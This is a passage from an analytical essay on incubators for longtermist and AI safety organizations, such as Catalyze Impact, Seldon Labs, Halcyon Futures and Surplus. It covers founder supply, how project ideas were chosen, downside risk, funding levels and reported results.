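An1lam's examples are all successes, so they show that first-time founders can do well but not how often. They also concern experience of founding rather than knowledge of a field. Bostrom was new to running an institute but had already studied existential risk. Another commenter made a similar point about Dropbox, whose founders could become the world's experts on storing files online just by building the product. The commenter argued that founders in AI or biology can't learn the field that way, and that a catastrophic failure there would matter far more.

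Catalyze Impact later brought AI safety researchers and entrepreneurial generalists together. Its proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, describes a three-month programme to help them find each other as co-founders. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze's job advertisement of September 2025 reports 11 incubated organizations and more than 200 applicants.

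One participant, Jai Dhyani, was an experienced machine learning engineer who had trained in AI safety but, by Dhyani's own account, had no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit. Within three months of the programme's end, Dhyani had more than a year of funding for Luthien, which develops safeguards for AI systems that might work against their operators. Catalyze chose to publish this testimonial, but it describes the kind of case An1lam had in mind.

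By then, training programmes had enlarged the pool of people who knew the field. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, told Catalyze's other potential donors that many MATS participants wanted to found organizations, though most had no entrepreneurial experience and few ways to meet a co-founder. The LE organizers had doubted that the supply of talent would soon improve, which now looks too pessimistic for AI safety, at least in terms of expertise. Catalyze still calls the shortage of talented founders the key bottleneck, although it has an interest in thinking so.

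### Ideas and the Existential Security Team

The available project ideas had also disappointed the organizers. Experts told them that no project was obviously the top priority and that the best choice depended on who was available to do it. The organizers concluded that finding longtermist ideas depended more on research, strategic thinking and forecasting than on looking for paying customers.

An1lam found that list suspiciously similar to what EAs already liked doing, and wanted founders to launch something early and then improve it. Leung saw no conflict between the two approaches. She believed careful thinking mattered more where feedback was slow, but said founders could still learn from ordinary startups.

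Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team tried the research-first approach in 2023. The organization's *Existential Security Incubation* lists the criteria for choosing projects: potential impact, cost, downside risk, ease of piloting, and neglectedness. Snodin, who led the team, reports that it started with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for 4. By December the team expected to launch one project with outside founders. That project would prepare university students for careers in US policy on AI risk. The team also ran an AI advocacy project itself.

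The incubation work took about 2.5 person-years of full-time work between April and December. Snodin estimated that five people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year, which is also about 2.5 person-years per project.

The team spent many of those hours on ideas it then abandoned. At least once, it investigated what looked like a gap and later found other organizations already working there. It had ranked ideas with a weighted factor model, which scores each idea on several criteria and gives some more weight than others. Snodin came to doubt this method because the results differed little from the team's first intuitions and the team had understood little about each project when scoring it. Snodin would have preferred to start by learning the views of central people in AI risk or building deep knowledge of one area, rather than by running faster experiments.

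Snodin gave three main reasons for turning away from incubation:

- **Funding.** Funders set a higher bar, took longer to decide and were more sceptical of incubation than the team had expected.
- **The focus on AI.** A couple of months in, the team narrowed its remit from all existential risks to AI. Its projects then rarely involved a product or gave quick feedback, and founders needed knowledge of the field, contacts and a strong motivation to reduce risk. Some ideas, such as a new research agenda, suited an existing organization better than a new one.
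- **Founders.** The team found fewer strong candidates than it had hoped for.

Snodin held the last view with low confidence. The team had completed a full founder search for only one project, and it couldn't offer candidates much financial security.

This second case makes it less likely that the LE team's troubles came only from its part-time fellowship or its choice of participants. The Existential Security Team used a different method and also found that ideas needed more work than expected and that strong founders were hard to find. But the two cases aren't fully independent, because both teams recruited from the same EA network. Funding had also tightened since mid-2022, so the two teams worked in quite different conditions.

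It also wasn't a fair test of the foundry model the LE organizers recommended, in which people with a background in a particular field would run a foundry in that field. Snodin describes the team as relatively junior generalists who knew less about AI risk than about, say, making civilization more resilient. Some members had co-founded projects before, but their backgrounds ranged from theoretical chemistry to criminal justice policy. Their results don't show whether a more specialized team would have done better.

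### Downside risk and short runways

The organizers reported that the LE panel's preference for short grants was not unusual, because some funders feared that new organizations might do harm. Funders might take more risk if founders understood the dangers, had active and trusted advisers, and tried risky steps briefly and on a small scale.

An1lam suspected that funders were applying an extreme form of the precautionary principle, under which they would refuse any idea that could do harm. In An1lam's view, they should instead fund projects with positive expected value, or ensure that their grants as a whole had positive expected value. A project's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, with harms counted as negative.

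Leung accepted much the same test. She would support a risky project if its expected value was still high after careful thought and the founder had found reasonable ways to limit the danger. The two sides still disagreed about how large the risk was. Leaving cost aside, a project whose possible harm is as large as its possible benefit passes the test if the benefit is more likely. If the harm could be ten times as large, the benefit has to be more than ten times as likely. The organizers thought the harm could exceed the benefit, while An1lam thought the worry was real but overblown. Neither side offered worked examples, and after Leung's reply An1lam wrote that they probably still differed on this point, though on little else.

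Another commenter, who had previously warned about accidental harm, mostly sided with An1lam. This commenter cared most about being able to shut down a project that turned out to be harmful, except where the damage would be very large from the start. Founders who take money and advice from someone are more likely to listen when that person tells them to stop. If that's right, an incubator can make risky projects safer by keeping in regular contact with their founders, though this doesn't necessarily justify three-month grants.

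Later programmes faced the problem in specific projects. According to Catalyze's introduction of its first cohort, Jacques Thibodeau planned to automate AI safety research with AI agents, and would keep some of the tools private partly because others could use them dangerously. Catalyze thought it was unlikely to speed up AI capabilities by mistake. Kidd thought this was possible and urged Catalyze to find an adviser with experience in judging this kind of research.

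Some later funders have also been more generous than the LE panel. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered each participant a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, while the LE fellowship spent $30,000 on stipends for all its participants combined. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* seeks about $50,000 to $300,000 to launch a new nonprofit. The LE panel's largest first payment was close to the bottom of that range.

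### The Y Combinator dispute

Y Combinator invests a standard sum in each startup in a batch, in return for a share of the company. It coaches the founders for about three months and then presents them to investors at a "demo day". Y Combinator can profit even if most of the startups fail, as long as a few become extremely valuable.

The LE organizers disagreed with the suggestion, which they often heard, that longtermism needed a Y Combinator. They counted hundreds of potential longtermist founders, compared with tens of thousands in the ordinary startup world, and saw very few existing longtermist startups to choose from. They also thought founders would need a different way of finding ideas and that the downside risk would be much greater.

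An1lam pointed out that the pool of founders was also smaller when Y Combinator began, and that a good programme could enlarge it. An1lam wanted a blend of the two communities' ways of thinking rather than an exact copy. Leung replied that her argument rested mostly on the different requirements, not the size of the pool. She credited the main point to "Jonas", presumably Jonas Vollmer, who seems to have written the comment arguing that people rarely come up with ambitious, well-targeted ideas and that nobody needed "another dozen donation apps". An1lam found this reasonable.

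A commenter with about two years of experience in both longtermist work and entrepreneurship explained why the two overlap so little. Startup founders succeed by making many cheap attempts, and a 10% success rate is very good for someone who can make a dozen a month. But the commenter sometimes went through about nine potentially lucrative ideas before finding one that might also do a lot of good.

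The organizers' claim that there were almost no longtermist ideas for startup-minded people no longer holds, at least for AI. Leading AI companies now buy services from young safety and security firms. Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator, says the startups in its first batch raised more than $10 million in total and that some won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When asked what difference the accelerator had made, co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of the total. Kran also said that Workshop Labs' funding round had succeeded because of the accelerator, and that it had protected one company from a predatory investor.

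Surplus, described in Manifund's *Surplus for massive public good*, is closer still to the original model. The funding platform Manifund and the San Francisco workspace Mox offer founders $100,000 through a SAFE, a contract that turns an investment into shares when the company later raises money. The SAFE caps the company's valuation at $2 million, so the investor gets at least 5% before later investors dilute the stake. The plan was for about ten founders to start in late July 2026, with two weeks to develop ideas and find co-founders and ten weeks of mentorship. This is roughly the blend An1lam proposed. Manifund set the demo day for 16 October 2026, so it's too early to know whether the startups will last.

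Surplus prefers companies to nonprofits because they get quicker feedback and can draw on more capital. It might give a committed nonprofit a grant but would "try to argue you out of this". A commenter on Manifund's EA Forum post noted that about half of the programme's examples were nonprofits or close to it, and asked how such ideas would make money. Seldon's results show that investors will fund some AI security companies, but not that those companies reduce catastrophic risk.

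### Specialized programmes

The LE organizers were keenest on three kinds of narrower programme that might divide up their broad mandate. These were foundries that each covered one cause area, matchmaking run by funders or new groups, and an incubator for medium-sized EA meta projects. They saw easy opportunities for the meta incubator and a decent supply of interested people. They also wanted a community where founders could find co-founders and advisers.

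A commenter named Ryan asked how this advice fitted with the uncertainty in the rest of the post. It's a good question, because a specialized programme can't easily switch fields if its first choice turns out to be poor. The Existential Security Team switched to AI risk when public concern about AI made that work look more tractable, but it then lacked the knowledge it needed. A broad programme keeps more options open, but its staff know less about each one.

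The later incubators have mostly specialized. Talos Network, for instance, is piloting one for organizations that work on European AI policy. Halcyon Futures gives grants to accomplished leaders and incubates nonprofits and companies that deal with the effects of advanced AI. Its founder, Mike McCormick, reports in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organizations in two years.

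| Programme | Applicants | Organizations | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Security Team, 2023 | Not reported | One external launch expected | About $65,000 set aside to start it |
| Catalyze Impact, 2024–25 | More than 200 | 11 took part | About $315,000 among three of them |
| Seldon Labs, first batch | Not reported | At least three | More than $10 million together |
| Halcyon Futures, first two years | Not reported | More than 20 | More than $300 million together |
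| Surplus, 2026 | At least 20 interviewed | About ten founders planned | $1.5 million for the programme itself |

The figures come from the programmes themselves, and none includes a survival rate. They also measure different things. Halcyon's total averages up to $15 million per organization, but one or two large companies could account for most of it.

Catalyze Impact's 11 organizations weren't all new. TamperSec, which makes security hardware for AI chips, had been working full time since September 2024, before the pilot began. Two others had nearly the same plan to automate AI safety research, and their founders, Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, went on to run Coordinal Research together. In its proposal, Catalyze had aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, which would mean four of the 11. When it reported results in 2025, the three it singled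 out as promising had raised about $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000. All three were far short of $1 million, but they had been going for only a few months, so the one-year deadline hadn't passed.

Participants estimated that the pilot had put them about 11 months ahead on average. That would be an excellent result for three months, but the estimate is open to the same doubt as the praise from Leung's startup clients.

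These results are only weak evidence for specialization over a generic incubator, because no broad longtermist incubator ran at the same time for comparison and most of the programmes specialized in AI, where interest and money were growing anyway. The results can't show whether an EA meta incubator would work.

### Who should run an incubator

The organizers had doubts about their own background. They wanted an incubator's staff to have founded organizations and advised startups, to know longtermist fields well enough to have their own views on what to start, and to have a good reputation with EA funders. They also looked for commitment, rigor and sociability.

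The organizers thought staff had to judge ideas themselves rather than leave this to outside experts, because they believed that whether an idea is good almost always depends on the founder. An expert can assess a plan for a biosecurity project, but only the staff know the person who would carry it out.

Snodin had a similar list, but added ready access to money for founders and enough conviction to withstand scepticism, and often advised people who wanted to start an incubator to found something else first. McCormick fits the description better than most. According to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, he was a partner at a venture capital firm managing more than $1 billion before he founded Halcyon. Halcyon also reports the largest results, though McCormick's access to investors may explain this more than his skill at judging ideas does.

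Catalyze is a partial counterexample. Kidd thought two of its three core members had little experience of founding or growing organizations, and none had much experience of AI safety grantmaking. Kidd gave it $15,000 anyway, partly because nobody else seemed ready to build such an incubator. Kidd was also an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and expected MATS alumni to join the programme. Catalyze planned to have an outside panel assess research proposals, which was close to what the LE organizers had warned against. It still attracted plenty of applicants and ran a programme that they rated highly. It is too early to know whether it chose the right projects.

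### Whether funding eased

In late 2023 Snodin expected funding for AI risk projects to improve significantly within one or two years, which seems to have been about right. FAR.AI obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that an international coalition has put £27 million into the Alignment Project, which has chosen its first 60 grants. Catalyze wrote in September 2025 that funding existed and founders were scarcer.

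New organizations may have benefited less than established ones like FAR.AI. Manifund's *Find funding fast* (summer 2026) describes a new $1 million grant round. Its organizers thought existing funders paid the least attention to small AI safety grants. Some funders still took months to decide, though others took days.

Incubators themselves also seem to raise money more easily now. Catalyze sought $635,000 for its pilot and by mid-2024 had raised about $130,000, enough for a reduced version. Surplus raised $1.5 million within about a month of its launch in 2026. Surplus could offer backers a stake in companies, which Catalyze's nonprofits could not, so the difference in fundraising is partly due to the change in model.
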